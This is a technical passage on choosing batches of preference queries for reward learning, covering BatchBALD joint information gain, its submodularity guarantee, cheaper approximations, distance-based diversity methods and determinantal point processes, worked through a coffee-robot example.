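Scoring a whole batch by its joint information gain accounts for the overlap between queries, which separate scores miss. Kirsch and colleagues call this score BatchBALD. A pool of 500,000 comparisons contains about 3 × 10⁵⁰ different batches of ten, too many for any program to score. BatchBALD therefore starts with an empty batch and repeatedly adds the query that raises the joint gain most.

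### Computing the joint gain

If the answers are independent given θ, the joint gain is the joint entropy of the answers minus the sum of their noise terms. A program can estimate this gain from M posterior samples in four steps.

1. For every query in the pool, compute the entropy of the answer under each posterior sample and average over the samples. This gives the noise terms, and the program needs to do it only once.
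2. List every joint answer to the batch. A comparison has two possible answers, so b comparisons have 2ᵇ joint answers.
3. For each joint answer, multiply the probabilities of its parts under each posterior sample, then average the M products.
4. Compute the entropy of the 2ᵇ averages and subtract the noise terms.

The order of multiplying and averaging in step 3 matters. The probability that the laptop query and its near-copy both get the answer "yes" is 0.9025 under one value of the laptop bit and 0.0025 under the other, for an average of 0.4525. Code that averages first gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This treats the answers as independent, so the score becomes the sum of the separate gains.

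The same error can occur if the program draws new posterior samples for each query. Networks that represent the belief by randomly switching off units do this by default, so Kirsch and colleagues hold the pattern of switched-off units fixed while they score the pool.

The products from step 3 are worth keeping. Here they are for a batch of the laptop query and the spill query, with one posterior sample for each combination of the two worries.

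| Answers (laptop, spill) | Both worries | Laptop only | Spills only | Neither | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 0.855 | 0.095 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| yes, no | 0.095 | 0.855 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.25 |
| no, yes | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.855 | 0.095 | 0.25 |
| no, no | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.095 | 0.855 | 0.25 |

Four equal averages have an entropy of 2 bits. Subtracting the noise terms of 0.286 and 0.469 gives the joint gain of 1.245 bits.

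To evaluate a candidate for the third query, the program multiplies each column by the probability of "yes" under that column's posterior sample, then does the same for "no", which turns the four rows into eight. The stored table is the same for every candidate in the pool, so the program only computes the new factor. After choosing a query, it stores the longer table and moves on to the next place in the batch.

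Each extra comparison doubles the number of rows in the table of joint answers. With 100 posterior samples and a pool of 500,000, the tenth pick takes about 5 × 10¹⁰ multiplications, and all ten picks take about twice that. When the table becomes too long, Kirsch and colleagues draw 10,000 joint answers at random instead of listing them all. To draw one, the program can choose a posterior sample and use its probabilities to generate an answer to each query already in the batch. It then lists every possible answer to the new query, so only the earlier answers are random. Every candidate can use the same draws, so some of the sampling error cancels when the program compares candidates.

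The researchers used whichever method was faster. Their images had ten classes, so four images had 10,000 joint answers, and the researchers switched methods at about that point. Each comparison has only two possible answers, so exact batches can be much larger. Thirteen comparisons have 8,192 joint answers, and 14 have 16,384. For choice queries with four options, the same limit allows six queries.

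### Why stepwise selection comes close to the best batch

The joint gain is submodular, meaning it has diminishing returns. Adding a query to a batch never increases the gain by more than adding it to only part of that batch would.

The proof is short. Adding query q to a batch A raises the joint gain by

H(q | A) − H(q | A, θ).

The first term is the entropy of the answer to q given the answers in A, averaged over what those answers might be. It cannot rise as A grows, because extra information never raises entropy on average. The second term is the entropy that remains when θ is also known. The proof needs the answers to be independent given θ. Those in A then reveal nothing more about the answer to q, so the second term equals the noise term of q whatever else is in the batch. The difference therefore cannot rise as A grows. It is also never negative, because it is a mutual information.

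The guarantee for stepwise selection follows from these two facts. Let G* be the joint gain of the best batch of size b, and let G be the gain that stepwise selection has reached so far. Adding all b queries of the best batch to the current one would bring the total to at least G*. At least one of them must therefore add (G* − G)/b or more, and by diminishing returns it would add at least that much if it came first. Stepwise selection picks the query that adds most, so every pick closes at least 1/b of the remaining gap. After b picks, the gap is at most

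(1 − 1/b)ᵇ G* ≤ G*/e,

and stepwise selection has at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible joint gain. Kirsch and colleagues take this result from a 1978 paper by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher. For small batches the bound is a little better: 75% for two queries and 65% for ten.

Stepwise selection usually does better than its bound. In the cutoff example with eight equally likely values, the best two-query batch divides the values into groups of three, three and two and gives 1.56 bits. Stepwise selection picks the middle cutoff first, which limits its batch to 1.5 bits, or 96% of the best.

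The comparison is only with other batches of the same size. With 1,024 values, no batch of ten cutoffs can give more than 3.46 bits, while ten questions asked in turn give 10 bits. Stepwise selection could therefore find the best batch and still get only about a third of the information that sequential questions would give. In an appendix, Kirsch and colleagues connect batch and sequential gains. The gain that a query adds to a batch is its gain after the answers to the earlier queries, averaged over the possible answers. They also claim that the gain after the actual answers can't exceed this average, but it can after a surprising answer, as in the earlier example.

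Errors in estimating information gain also weaken the guarantee. If each pick can fall short of the best available one by up to ε bits, a batch of b queries can lose up to bε bits more. For ten queries and errors of 0.05 bits, that is up to half a bit. Even if the gains are calculated exactly, the guarantee applies only to the belief the program has stored. If its posterior samples are poor, the batch is near-optimal for the wrong belief.

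### When answers share their noise

Suppose there is an even chance that a labeller has mixed up the two buttons and reverses every answer. The laptop query alone then gives no information about θ. A test question with an obvious answer gives none either, but it shows whether the labeller is reversing the answers. Together, the two questions can give the full 0.714 bits. Returns increase here because each question is informative about θ only when combined with the other. Stepwise selection would score both at zero and might never choose either.

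*Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* includes a proof for the independent case and a counterexample of this general kind. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review of how people's corrections train image-labelling systems, notes that the probabilities of individual labels don't determine their joint distribution. A program needs either conditional independence or an explicit model of how the labels depend on one another. For preference queries, the simplest such model would probably include the labeller's state, such as whether they have mixed up the buttons, among the unknowns in θ. The answers would then be independent given θ again, but the program would also count what it learned about the labeller as information gain.

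Diminishing returns also depend on measuring progress in bits. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) shows that they can fail for decision-theoretic value, which counts only improvements in what the system does. If the robot changes its path only after two answers agree, the first answer adds no value and the second adds a great deal. The 63% guarantee therefore does not carry over to scores based on the loss from acting on a wrong guess.

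### A third question for the coffee robot

Suppose the laptop query and the spill query are already in the batch. The third query from the pool can be a repeat of either one or a new query that asks whether the person has exactly one of the two worries. The new query has an error rate of 20%.

| Third query | Gain on its own | Added to the batch | Joint gain of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spill query again | 0.531 | 0.211 | 1.456 |
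| Laptop query again | 0.714 | 0.167 | 1.411 |
| Exactly one worry? | 0.278 | 0.139 | 1.384 |

The best choice is to repeat the spill query. It has a lower separate gain than the laptop query, but its first answer was noisier and left more to find out.

The answer to the query in the last row is independent of the laptop answer, because someone who worries about the laptop is as likely as not to worry about spills too. It is independent of the spill answer for the same reason. But the two earlier answers together predict it correctly 72% of the time, so the query loses half of its gain in the batch. A method that checks a new query against each earlier query separately would find no overlap.

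A linear reward with one weight for each worry can't produce this query, though a neural network can. Linear rewards have milder versions of the same problem. Suppose the robot asks whether the laptop matters more than the person, whether the person matters more than keeping the cup upright, and whether keeping the cup upright matters more than the laptop. If whoever answers never makes mistakes and all six orders of importance are equally likely, the three answers give log₂ 6 = 2.585 bits, and the overlap is 0.415 bits. Each pair of answers overlaps by only 0.082 bits, or 0.245 bits across the three pairs. The rest of the overlap arises because consistent weights rule out answering in a circle, a constraint that involves all three answers.

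### How many posterior samples a batch needs

A joint gain estimated from M posterior samples can't exceed log₂ M bits, however informative the batch really is, because answers can't remove more entropy than the sampled belief started with.

An ensemble of five models can reach its ceiling of 2.3 bits in three queries if its models give confident predictions and the pool contains comparisons that split them in every possible way. The first query divides the models into groups of two and three and gives 0.97 bits. The second adds 0.95 bits and leaves only two models that agree on both queries. The third separates those two and adds the last 0.40 bits. Every remaining query then adds nothing, so the program's tie-breaking rule determines the other seven queries in a batch of ten. If the rule takes the first query on the list, all seven could be near-copies.

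With noisy answers, the later picks still add a little, but their scores measure only how well they tell the five models apart. A query on which all five models agree scores zero, even if the real uncertainty about it is large.

The next table shows how the estimate improves with more samples. In this example, θ consists of ten independent weights, each equally likely to be high or low, and each of ten comparisons reveals a different weight without error. The true joint gain is therefore 10 bits.

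| Posterior samples | Ceiling in bits | Average estimate in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 9.9 |

The estimate is too low even when the ceiling is about equal to the true gain, because random samples don't cover all the possibilities evenly. As a rule of thumb, an estimate within about one bit of log₂ M is a sign that the batch is too large for the number of samples. Drawing more samples takes little compute when the belief has a convenient form. With an ensemble, every extra sample is another network to train, so a smaller batch may be better.

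### Results on images

Kirsch and colleagues tested BatchBALD on image classification in 2019, with networks that were small even then. They judged selection methods by how well models performed after training on the labels selected by each method, the same standard used in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026). The table gives the median number of labels over six runs, all with batches of ten.

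| Dataset | Accuracy reached | Labels needed, joint score | Labels needed, top-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 90 | 120 |
| MNIST | 95% | 200 | 250 |
| CINIC-10 | 59% | 1,170 | 1,330 |

On MNIST, joint scoring in batches of ten did almost as well as choosing one image at a time and took much less time overall. In an earlier paper, top-scoring selection needed 145 and 335 labels, so better training accounts for part of the progress since then.

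CINIC-10 is a harder collection of 270,000 small colour photographs. The researchers started from a network already trained on other images. Joint scoring needed 12% fewer labels to reach 59% accuracy, but it did better only after about 500 labels. On EMNIST, joint scoring beat both random selection and top-scoring selection, which had failed to beat random selection. Joint scoring also chose images that covered the 47 classes more evenly.

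The benefit of joint scoring held up when the researchers doubled the MNIST batch size from five to ten but shrank slightly at 40, which they suggest may be due to noise in the estimate. The ceiling could be another reason, since they used 100 posterior samples and the 40 images had to share at most 6.6 bits. Joint scoring can still work when the score saturates. In the test with repeated digits, the researchers used only ten samples for batches of ten, a ceiling of 3.3 bits, and it still worked despite the copies. The early picks in a batch may matter most, and the later ones do little harm as long as they are not all copies of one another.

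None of these experiments used preference queries. Image labels have more possible values than answers to comparisons and are usually much less noisy. Since noise reduces the overlap in information between queries, joint scoring could well have a smaller advantage over top-scoring selection for preferences.

### Cheaper scores

Joint scoring is slow with many classes. Rubashevskii and colleagues timed the selection of a batch from about 50,000 images with ten classes.

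| Method | Batch of 10 | Batch of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-scoring selection | 5 s | 5 s |
| Joint score | 269 s | 839 s |
| Pairwise approximation | 18 s | 20 s |

The pairwise approximation in the last row is their own method, which they call Large BatchBALD. It adds up the separate gains and subtracts the overlap between each pair of queries:

joint gain ≈ sum of separate gains − sum of I(qᵢ; qⱼ) over all pairs,

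where I(qᵢ; qⱼ) is the mutual information between two predicted answers. The formula as they print it counts every pair twice. For the laptop query and its near-copy, this would give 0.33 bits instead of the correct 0.88, so an implementation should count each pair once.

The corrected formula is exact for two queries, but for three or more it can overestimate or underestimate the joint gain. In the coffee example, it gives the "exactly one worry" query its full 0.278 bits and so ranks it above repeating the spill query, even though the repeat is the better choice. When many queries are about the same thing, the formula subtracts too much. Three copies of the laptop query have a joint gain of 0.96 bits, but the formula gives 0.50, and for ten copies it gives −17.5 bits. This strongly favours variety, which helps if the pool contains other useful questions. If only one thing is left to learn,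 the formula can exclude repeats that would still be worth asking.

Kirsch independently developed the same idea and extended it to a family called k-BALD, which can also include terms for groups of three or more queries. On MNIST, k-BALD was much faster than the full joint score and performed similarly. Kirsch also suggested estimating the quality of the approximation as the batch grows and using that estimate to decide when to stop adding queries.

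Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning*, choose queries more simply, by drawing them at random, with higher-scoring queries more likely to be drawn. In the main version, the probability of drawing a query is proportional to its separate gain raised to a power α. Setting α to 0 makes every query equally likely, and a very large α gives top-scoring selection. The usual setting is 1. The method doesn't calculate overlap between queries, so it is as fast as top-scoring selection. In their timings, selecting a batch of ten took 0.2 seconds, compared with 566 seconds using the joint score. The joint score took more than eight hours for a batch of 500.

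If the pool contains only the laptop query, its near-copy and the spill query, a random draw of two with α = 1 gives 1.09 bits on average. Top-scoring selection gives 0.88 bits and stepwise selection gives 1.245. On a version of MNIST with repeated images, random draws clearly beat top-scoring selection and roughly matched the joint score. They beat the joint score after the researchers tuned α, but tuning requires labels that a real project may not have. Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues found no case where top-scoring selection was better and concluded that there is no reason to keep using it.

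Another experiment tested how quickly separate scores go out of date. When images were selected using scores frozen after 20 labels, accuracy matched that of normal one-at-a-time selection for about 20 more labels and then fell behind. When the scores were frozen at 120 labels instead, the next 50 picks were as good as if the scores had been updated every time. Large batches therefore do less harm later in training.

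Rubashevskii and colleagues found that random draws also improved their pairwise method, and the combination was the best or close to the best on most of their datasets. The full joint score did surprisingly badly in some of these tests, and on images of clothing it was no better than top-scoring selection. The main experiments used ensembles of five, so the joint score of a batch of ten could not exceed 2.3 bits. This ceiling may explain some of the poor results but not all of them, because random draws also beat the joint score on MNIST when the researchers represented the belief by switching off units instead.

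These shortcuts are less useful for comparisons. By Kirsch and colleagues' formula for computation, choosing a batch of ten queries takes about fifty times less computation when each query has two possible answers than when each has ten. It therefore seems reasonable to use the exact joint score for up to about 13 comparisons and consider the shortcuts for larger batches. Simpler methods are still common. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for fine-tuning models that handle both text and images, takes the ten highest separate scores from a random subset of 1,000 items. The subset is meant to save time, but it also makes near-copies less likely to appear together. If an item in the subset has three copies elsewhere in a pool of 200,000, the chance that the subset also contains any of them is about 1.5%.

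### Queries with different costs

Some queries take longer to answer than others. A person may need a minute to watch two long trajectories and a few seconds for two short ones. *ConBatch-BAL* (Morato, Andriotis and Khademi, 2025) studies how to choose batches under a fixed budget. In its application, inspectors travel around Rotterdam to classify buildings, and the budget limits the distance they cover.

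One rule for filling a batch takes the query that adds the most information among those that fit the remaining budget. Another divides the remaining budget evenly over the remaining places in the batch and considers only queries that use less than one place's share. With limits on travel distance, both rules reached the highest accuracy targets in 20% to 43% fewer rounds than random selection on one set of buildings, and in 50% to 80% fewer on another. Each result comes from five runs.

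The rules differed more when the price of a label depended on the district. Many of the informative buildings were in an expensive district, and the even split made their labels unaffordable. With one tight budget, the second rule did worse than random selection. The first rule selected a few expensive labels and did better.

Morato and colleagues warn that the 63% guarantee may not hold under a budget. The proof assumes that every query takes up one place in the batch. Suppose the budget is ten minutes, and the pool contains one ten-minute query worth 0.7 bits and ten unrelated one-minute queries worth 0.5 bits each. The first rule picks the long query and gets 0.7 bits, while the ten short ones would have given 5 bits. Ranking queries by added bits per minute solves this case, but it can also go wrong, for instance by choosing a very short query that leaves too little time for a much better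 one.

### Better posterior samples for reward models

All of these scores depend on the posterior samples, and good samples are hard to get for neural reward models. Zhou and Biyik's subspace method, PreferenceEKF, describes the belief as a normal distribution over 200 directions in the space of network weights. After each answer, it updates the mean and spread with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements. Each update uses only the newest answer, while an ensemble normally has to retrain on all the answers so far.

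In tests on 12 simulated control tasks with 60 comparisons each, PreferenceEKF learned at least as well as four other ways of representing the belief, and ran about five times faster than an ensemble. The ensemble had five models in the main test, while the other methods had 100 samples. PreferenceEKF was still the most successful when every method used five, so its samples seem to be better as well as more numerous.

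These experiments used one comparison at a time, which can give at most 1 bit, well below the 2.3-bit ceiling of an ensemble of five. Using 100 samples raises the ceiling to 6.6 bits, which should matter more for batches, but nobody has yet shown this for PreferenceEKF. The labels were mostly simulated, and none of the methods predicted preferences well on a dataset with answers from many different people. The networks had only two layers of 64 units, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models the size of large language models.

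Joint scoring also depends on how the predictions for different queries vary together across posterior samples. The researchers checked the accuracy and calibration of predictions only for one query at a time, and a belief can get each of those predictions right but still be wrong about how they vary together. They name joint predictions as a direction for future work.

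## Spreading a batch out by clustering and distance

Measuring how far apart the queries are is a way to avoid near-copies with less computation. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) proposed doing this in two stages. The program first scores every query in the pool separately and keeps only the highest scorers. It then uses the distances between their feature-difference vectors ψ to spread the batch out among them.

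The first stage removes queries that are unusual but useless, and the second removes near-copies. For a batch of ten, Bıyık and Sadigh keep 200 of 500,000 queries in the first stage, or 20 for each place in the batch. Biyik and colleagues use the same ratio. The first stage also makes the second practical to compute, because 200 queries have only 19,900 pairwise distances, while the full pool has about 125 billion.

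### How many queries to keep

The cutoff example with 1,024 equally likely values and no mistakes shows the effect of the first cut's size. A question with cutoff c has ψ = (1, −c, 0), so the distance between two questions is the difference between their cutoffs. Suppose the second stage starts with the highest-scoring question, then repeatedly adds the question farthest from its nearest neighbour in the batch until the batch has three questions.

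| Questions kept | Cutoffs in the batch | Joint gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 511.5, 512.5, 513.5 | 1.02 |
| 60 | 482.5, 512.5, 541.5 | 1.32 |
| 200 | 412.5, 512.5, 611.5 | 1.71 |
| 513 | 256.5, 512.5, 768.5 | 2.00 |
| 800 | 112.5, 512.5, 911.5 | 1.76 |
| 1,023 (all) | 1.5, 512.5, 1,023.5 | 1.02 |

If the first cut keeps only three questions, the second stage has to take all three, which is the same as picking the top-scoring questions. If the first cut keeps every question, the second stage picks questions at the ends of the range, where the answers are almost entirely predictable. Both batches give 1.02 bits of information.

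Keeping 20 questions per place would keep only 60 here, which is far too few. The right number depends on how finely the pool covers the possible questions, so no fixed multiple of b suits every pool. But a single unknown trade-off is a severe test, because the best questions all lie close together on one line. With several unknown weights, the top 200 will usually point in several directions.

For a batch of ten comparisons, a program can try several sizes for the initial shortlist and keep the batch with the highest joint information gain. It can also score only a random subset of the pool, which covers almost the same range of questions as the full pool. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for training simulated robots from preferences, starts with such a subset.

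### Medoids and the convex hull

The simplest of Bıyık and Sadigh's second-stage procedures groups the remaining queries into b clusters by the Euclidean distance between their ψ vectors. It then selects the medoid of each cluster, which is the member with the smallest average distance to the others.

The better-known k-means algorithm would instead use the centre of each cluster, which is an average of several ψ vectors. There may be no two trajectories with exactly that difference. Even if there are, the query comparing them may have a lower information gain than the queries in the cluster. The k-medoids algorithm always returns a real query from those kept after the first cut. K-medoids is slower than k-means, but Biyik and colleagues point to fast approximations.

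Choosing medoids can leave the most informative query in the pool out of the batch, because a medoid is the most typical member of its cluster, regardless of its score. An easy change would be to take the highest-scoring member of each cluster instead.

Medoids also tend to lie inside the cloud of points, so they are closer together than they need to be. Boundary medoid selection therefore finds the convex hull of the remaining ψ vectors, which is the smallest region without dents that contains them all, and runs k-medoids only on the points along its edge.

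How well this works depends on the number of features. In the cutoff example all the points lie on a line, so the hull has only two corners, too few for a batch of three. With 200 points in general position in 199 or more dimensions, every point is a corner of the hull, so the extra step removes nothing. Language-model features often have thousands of dimensions. The APReL library of Bıyık and colleagues includes the method with a warning that finding the hull efficiently isn't always possible and that the queries must be points in a Euclidean space.

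### Successive elimination by hand

Bıyık and Sadigh's third procedure, successive elimination, uses the scores in both stages. It finds the two closest remaining queries, drops the one with the lower score, and repeats until b queries are left.

Suppose the coffee robot doesn't know whether the person wants the cup carried high or low, or whether they want it carried fast or slowly. The four combinations are equally likely, with weights of 1 or −1 on height and on speed, and β is 2.94 as before. Five comparisons remain after the first cut, and the batch has room for two.

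| Query | ψ (height, speed) | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.71 |
| 2 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.64 |
| 3 | (−0.98, −0.02) | 0.70 |
| 4 | (0, 0.75) | 0.53 |
| 5 | (0.1, 0.6) | 0.40 |

1. Queries 1 and 2 are closest, at a distance of 0.14. Query 2 has the lower gain and drops out.
2. Queries 4 and 5 are now closest, at 0.18, and query 5 drops out.
3. Query 4 is about 1.25 from both query 1 and query 3, which are 1.98 apart. It has a lower gain than either, so it drops out.

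The batch consists of queries 1 and 3. The first two steps removed near-copies, as intended. In the third step, no two remaining queries were close, but the procedure had to drop one anyway because the batch was still too large. Successive elimination has no setting for trading off distance against information.

Successive elimination drops a query only in favour of a higher-scoring one, so the top-scoring query in the pool always stays in the batch. Bıyık and Sadigh use this to prove that, with b ln(1/ε) times as many queries as the best adaptive strategy, where b is the batch size, successive elimination removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume. For batches of ten, getting within 5% takes about 30 times as many queries. The proof relies only on the top-scoring query in each batch and would hold even if the other nine were copies of it, so it isn't evidence that spreading the batch out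 helps.

The evidence for spreading a batch out comes from experiments. Bıyık and Sadigh tested the procedures on an artificial system where the program could set the features directly. Over ten runs, successive elimination learned fastest on average, followed by boundary medoids, medoids and top-scoring selection. In their significance tests, they treated nine stages of each run as separate results. Successive stages of one run are hardly independent, so the p-values are probably too small. In the later comparison by Biyik and colleagues, which used 100 simulated users, successive elimination came second overall to a method based on determinantal point processes.

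### Reversed questions

Queries 1 and 3 are almost the same question, although they look like the most varied pair on the list. Query 1 asks whether the person prefers a high path to a low one, and query 3 asks whether they prefer a low path to a high one. Swapping a query's two options turns ψ into −ψ. The answer carries the same information, but the two versions lie on opposite sides of zero, so the Euclidean distance between them can be large.

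The joint gain of queries 1 and 3 is 0.88 bits, whereas queries 1 and 4, which ask about different things, would have given 1.25 bits. The error is worst for the ψ vectors that are farthest apart, because the distance between ψ and −ψ is twice the length of ψ.

If the program shows the options in random order, about half of near-copies are reversed. Every good question then appears as two groups of points, so ten clusters may cover only about five different questions. A reversed repeat can show whether someone tends to pick the first option, but the program should choose such repeats deliberately.

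Ordering the options by a fixed rule brings some near-copies together but separates others. For example, the program could reverse any comparison whose first feature difference is negative. Query 3 would become (0.98, 0.02), right beside query 1. But (0.01, 1) and (−0.01, 1) are also near-copies, and this rule turns the second into (0.01, −1), which is far from the first. With two or more features, any such rule separates some near-copies, because if ψ turns gradually until it points the opposite way, the rule has to switch the order somewhere along the way.

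Comparing up to sign avoids this. The program calculates the distance both ways and takes the smaller:

d(i, j) = min(‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖, ‖ψᵢ + ψⱼ‖).

With this distance, successive elimination first compares queries 1 and 3, which are now only 0.03 apart, and drops query 3. It then drops queries 2 and 5, leaving the better batch of 1 and 4. K-medoids also works with this distance because it needs only pairwise distances. For the convex hull, the program can add the mirror image of every point before finding the boundary.

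This formula does not fix other problems with distances between ψ vectors. Measuring height in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its differences by 100, so height would dominate the clusters. Two questions with vectors ψ and 2ψ can be far apart, even though a person who makes no mistakes would answer both the same way. Once the system has learned how much the person cares about speed, differences in speed still add to the distance but no longer make two questions usefully different.

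Comparing predicted answers solves all of these problems. For each query, the program lists the probability of one answer under every posterior sample, and it calculates the correlation r between the lists for two queries. Reversing a question only flips the sign of r, so 1 − r² can serve as the distance. Euclidean distance between the lists would still depend on the order of the options, since reversing a question turns each probability p into 1 − p. Mutual information between the predicted answers does not depend on that order, and it accounts for noise. It is 0.54 bits for queries 1 and 3, and zero for queries 1 and 4.

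The procedures in Bıyık and Sadigh and in Biyik and colleagues use plain Euclidean distance on ψ, with no correction for order. APReL is more flexible because its procedures work with whichever distance measure they are given. Anyone using such code can test it by computing the distance between a query and its reverse, which should be zero.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that neither their method nor the 2018 one handles the order of the options. They expect little harm, because a random pool is very unlikely to contain the same two recordings in both orders. Such exact repeats are unlikely, but two pairs of similar recordings are as likely to be in opposite orders as in the same order. The correction takes one line of code, so it seems worth making even if the effect is small.

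### Farthest-point selection without good features

The rule behind the cutoff table is farthest-point selection, which repeatedly adds the query farthest from the current batch. This approximately minimises the largest distance from any query in the pool to its nearest neighbour in the batch. Researchers often call the rule core-set selection, after a method that Sener and Savarese developed for image classifiers. *AMPO* (2025) describes a core-set as a small subset of the data on which any model's loss is close to its loss on the full dataset.

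Lee and colleagues tried this rule on Quadruped, a simulated four-legged robot that learns to walk. A program with access to the true reward answered 1,000 or 2,000 comparisons of short movement segments, in batches of 100 or 200. To measure the distance between comparisons, the researchers represented each one by joining all the robot's states from its two 50-step segments. They also tested hybrid rules that first kept the most uncertain comparisons and then spread the batch over those.

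Over ten runs, the methods that chose by uncertainty alone did best. Methods that also considered coverage did no better than random selection and took longer. When the simulated teacher could call two segments equally good, the uncertainty methods received more of these ties than the other methods but still learned more.

This is evidence against the two-stage recipe, though perhaps mainly against the distance measure used in this experiment. Two segments can differ in hundreds of joint positions and still show equally good walking. In Bıyık and Sadigh's tasks, people had chosen a few features that mattered for the reward. Lee and colleagues had also trained the robot to explore varied movements before the first question, so random batches may already have been varied enough.

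*AMPO* applies a similar idea to chatbots. It sorts a set of responses into clusters and takes the worst-rated one from each as an example of what to avoid. *AMPO* reports that covering the clusters can work better than selecting by score alone when the ratings are noisy or the model has rare but severe failures. The method selects responses to train on, not questions for people to answer, so this result is little help in deciding how to use people's time. The method does show a way to use a score within each cluster.

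### Clustering gradient vectors

When the reward model is a neural network, there is no fixed ψ to cluster. BADGE, which Ash and colleagues introduced for image classifiers, uses gradients instead. A gradient lists how much the training loss would change with a small change in each of the network's weights. BADGE has three steps when adapted to comparisons.

1. Treat the answer that the model thinks more likely as if the person had given it.
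2. Calculate the gradient of the loss for that answer, using only the network's last layer.
3. Draw the batch at random, one query at a time, with probability proportional to the squared distance from the nearest gradient already in the batch.

For a linear reward, the gradient has length β(1 − p)‖ψ‖, where p is the probability of the likelier answer. Predictable questions have short gradients that lie close together near zero, so the random draws tend not to select them. This reduces the need for a separate first cut. But the length doesn't distinguish noise from uncertainty about θ. A question the person would be equally likely to answer either way can have a long gradient even if the answer would add no information about θ. A first cut by information gain would remove such questions.

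Gradients also partly solve the problem of reversed questions. Swapping the options reverses both ψ and the predicted answer, and the two changes cancel. But near-copies can still have gradients that are far apart when the options are nearly tied. Suppose the current estimate of θ is (1, 1) and β is 1. The comparisons (1, −0.9) and (0.9, −1) are near-copies, but the model narrowly predicts the first option in one and the second in the other. Their gradients therefore point in almost opposite directions and are 1.28 apart. With the same predicted answer, they would be less than 0.1 apart. Comparing the gradients up to sign fixes this too.

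### When distance is worth using

For small batches of comparisons, there is less reason to use any of these shortcuts after the first cut. With 200 queries left and 1,000 posterior samples, choosing the tenth comparison by the exact joint gain takes about 2 × 10⁸ multiplications, which should take a modern processor less than a second. The joint gain automatically accounts for reversed questions and includes overlap among three or more queries, which pairwise distances miss.

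Distances are more useful for large batches, where exact joint scoring becomes slow. They also help when the belief is a small ensemble, because the number of models doesn't limit the distances between ψ vectors, although it still limits the scores used to make the first cut.

### What ten people's answers showed

In the ten-person study described earlier, which Bıyık and Sadigh first reported in 2018, the program chose the batches by successive elimination. It scored the queries by volume removal, so the study did not test successive elimination with information gain.

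The participants, aged 18 to 53, had never used either simulator. The researchers asked them to aim for safety and efficiency in the driving task. Most ended up with similar weights, but two differed about collisions. One preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and the other regarded some collisions as near misses, acceptable for the sake of speed. The system was also less certain about these two people's weights.

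In the tossing task, people could choose either of two baskets as the target, and the learned weights reflected their choices. Three people preferred the nearer basket. Some of those who preferred the farther one would rather see the robot throw too far than hit the wrong basket, because a long throw was at least an attempt. Others were unsure how to judge a ball that fell between the baskets, and the estimated distribution over their weights remained wide.

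These results are good evidence that the whole procedure can recover different and recognisable preferences from real, noisy answers. They don't show that successive elimination helped, because nobody answered batches chosen at random or by top scores. With 150 answers per task and only four features, random questions might have been enough. The researchers also judged how many answers were sufficient by watching the behaviour that the learned weights produced. A fairer test would be to give the same people batches from two methods and measure how well each set of learned weights predicts their answers to separate questions.

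## Determinantal point processes

A determinantal point process (DPP) is a probability distribution over subsets of a pool that gives low probability to sets of similar items. Biyik and colleagues adapt it so that the most probable batches contain queries that are both informative and different from one another. Successive elimination also uses both scores and distances, but only the DPP has a setting for how much weight each gets.

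### Why a determinant penalises similarity

A DPP starts from a kernel matrix L with one row and one column for every query in the pool. The diagonal entry Lᵢᵢ measures how desirable query i is, and Lᵢⱼ measures how similar queries i and j are. For a set of queries A, let L_A be the part of the matrix that contains only the rows and columns of those queries. The probability of A is proportional to the determinant of this smaller matrix:

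P(A) ∝ det(L_A).

For two queries, the determinant is L₁₁L₂₂ − L₁₂². If both diagonal entries are 1 and the similarity is s, this equals 1 − s². The determinant is then 1 for two unrelated queries, 0.19 for two queries with a similarity of 0.9, and 0 for two identical queries.

Geometrically, each query can be represented as an arrow whose length depends on its score, with a small angle between the arrows of similar queries. The determinant for two queries is the squared area of the parallelogram their arrows span, so it grows with longer arrows and wider angles. For three queries it is a squared volume, which is close to zero if the arrows nearly lie in one plane. The determinant can therefore reflect overlap among three queries that isn't apparent from any single pair.

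The kernel has to be positive semidefinite. Otherwise, some batches of queries would have negative determinants and therefore negative probabilities.

A plain DPP doesn't fix the size of the set. With two queries at a similarity of 0.9, the empty set has weight 1 by convention, each query alone has weight 1, and the pair has weight 0.19. The program would draw an empty batch 31% of the time. The fixed-size version considers only sets of b queries and divides by the sum of their determinants:

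P(A) = det(L_A) / (sum of det(L_B) over all sets B of size b).

A k-DPP is a determinantal point process that selects batches of a fixed size k. *Diverse Mini-Batch Selection in Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Chemical Exploration* (2025) uses one to pick varied training batches for a program that designs drug molecules.

### A kernel for preference queries

Biyik and colleagues measure similarity with a Gaussian function of the distance between feature-difference vectors:

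Sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖² / (2σ²)).

Two queries have a similarity of 1 if they have the same ψ, 0.61 at a distance of σ, 0.14 at 2σ, and 0.01 at 3σ, so σ determines which queries count as near-copies. If σ is much smaller than the gaps between queries, every similarity is close to zero and the method just selects the top-scoring queries. The researchers set σ to the expected distance between the two nearest of b random points in a unit cube with one dimension per feature. This assumes that features range from about 0 to 1, so it makes sense to rescale them first.

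*Diverse Mini-Batch Selection* uses a simpler similarity, the dot product of two feature vectors. This would work badly for a robot with four features, because at most four vectors can be linearly independent in four dimensions, so every batch of five or more queries would have a determinant of zero. With the Gaussian similarity, batches of any size can have a nonzero determinant.

The full kernel multiplies each similarity by the scores of the two queries, raised to a power. With qᵢ for the information gain of query i,

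Lᵢⱼ = qᵢ^(γ/α) Sᵢⱼ qⱼ^(γ/α), and P(A) ∝ det(L_A)^α.

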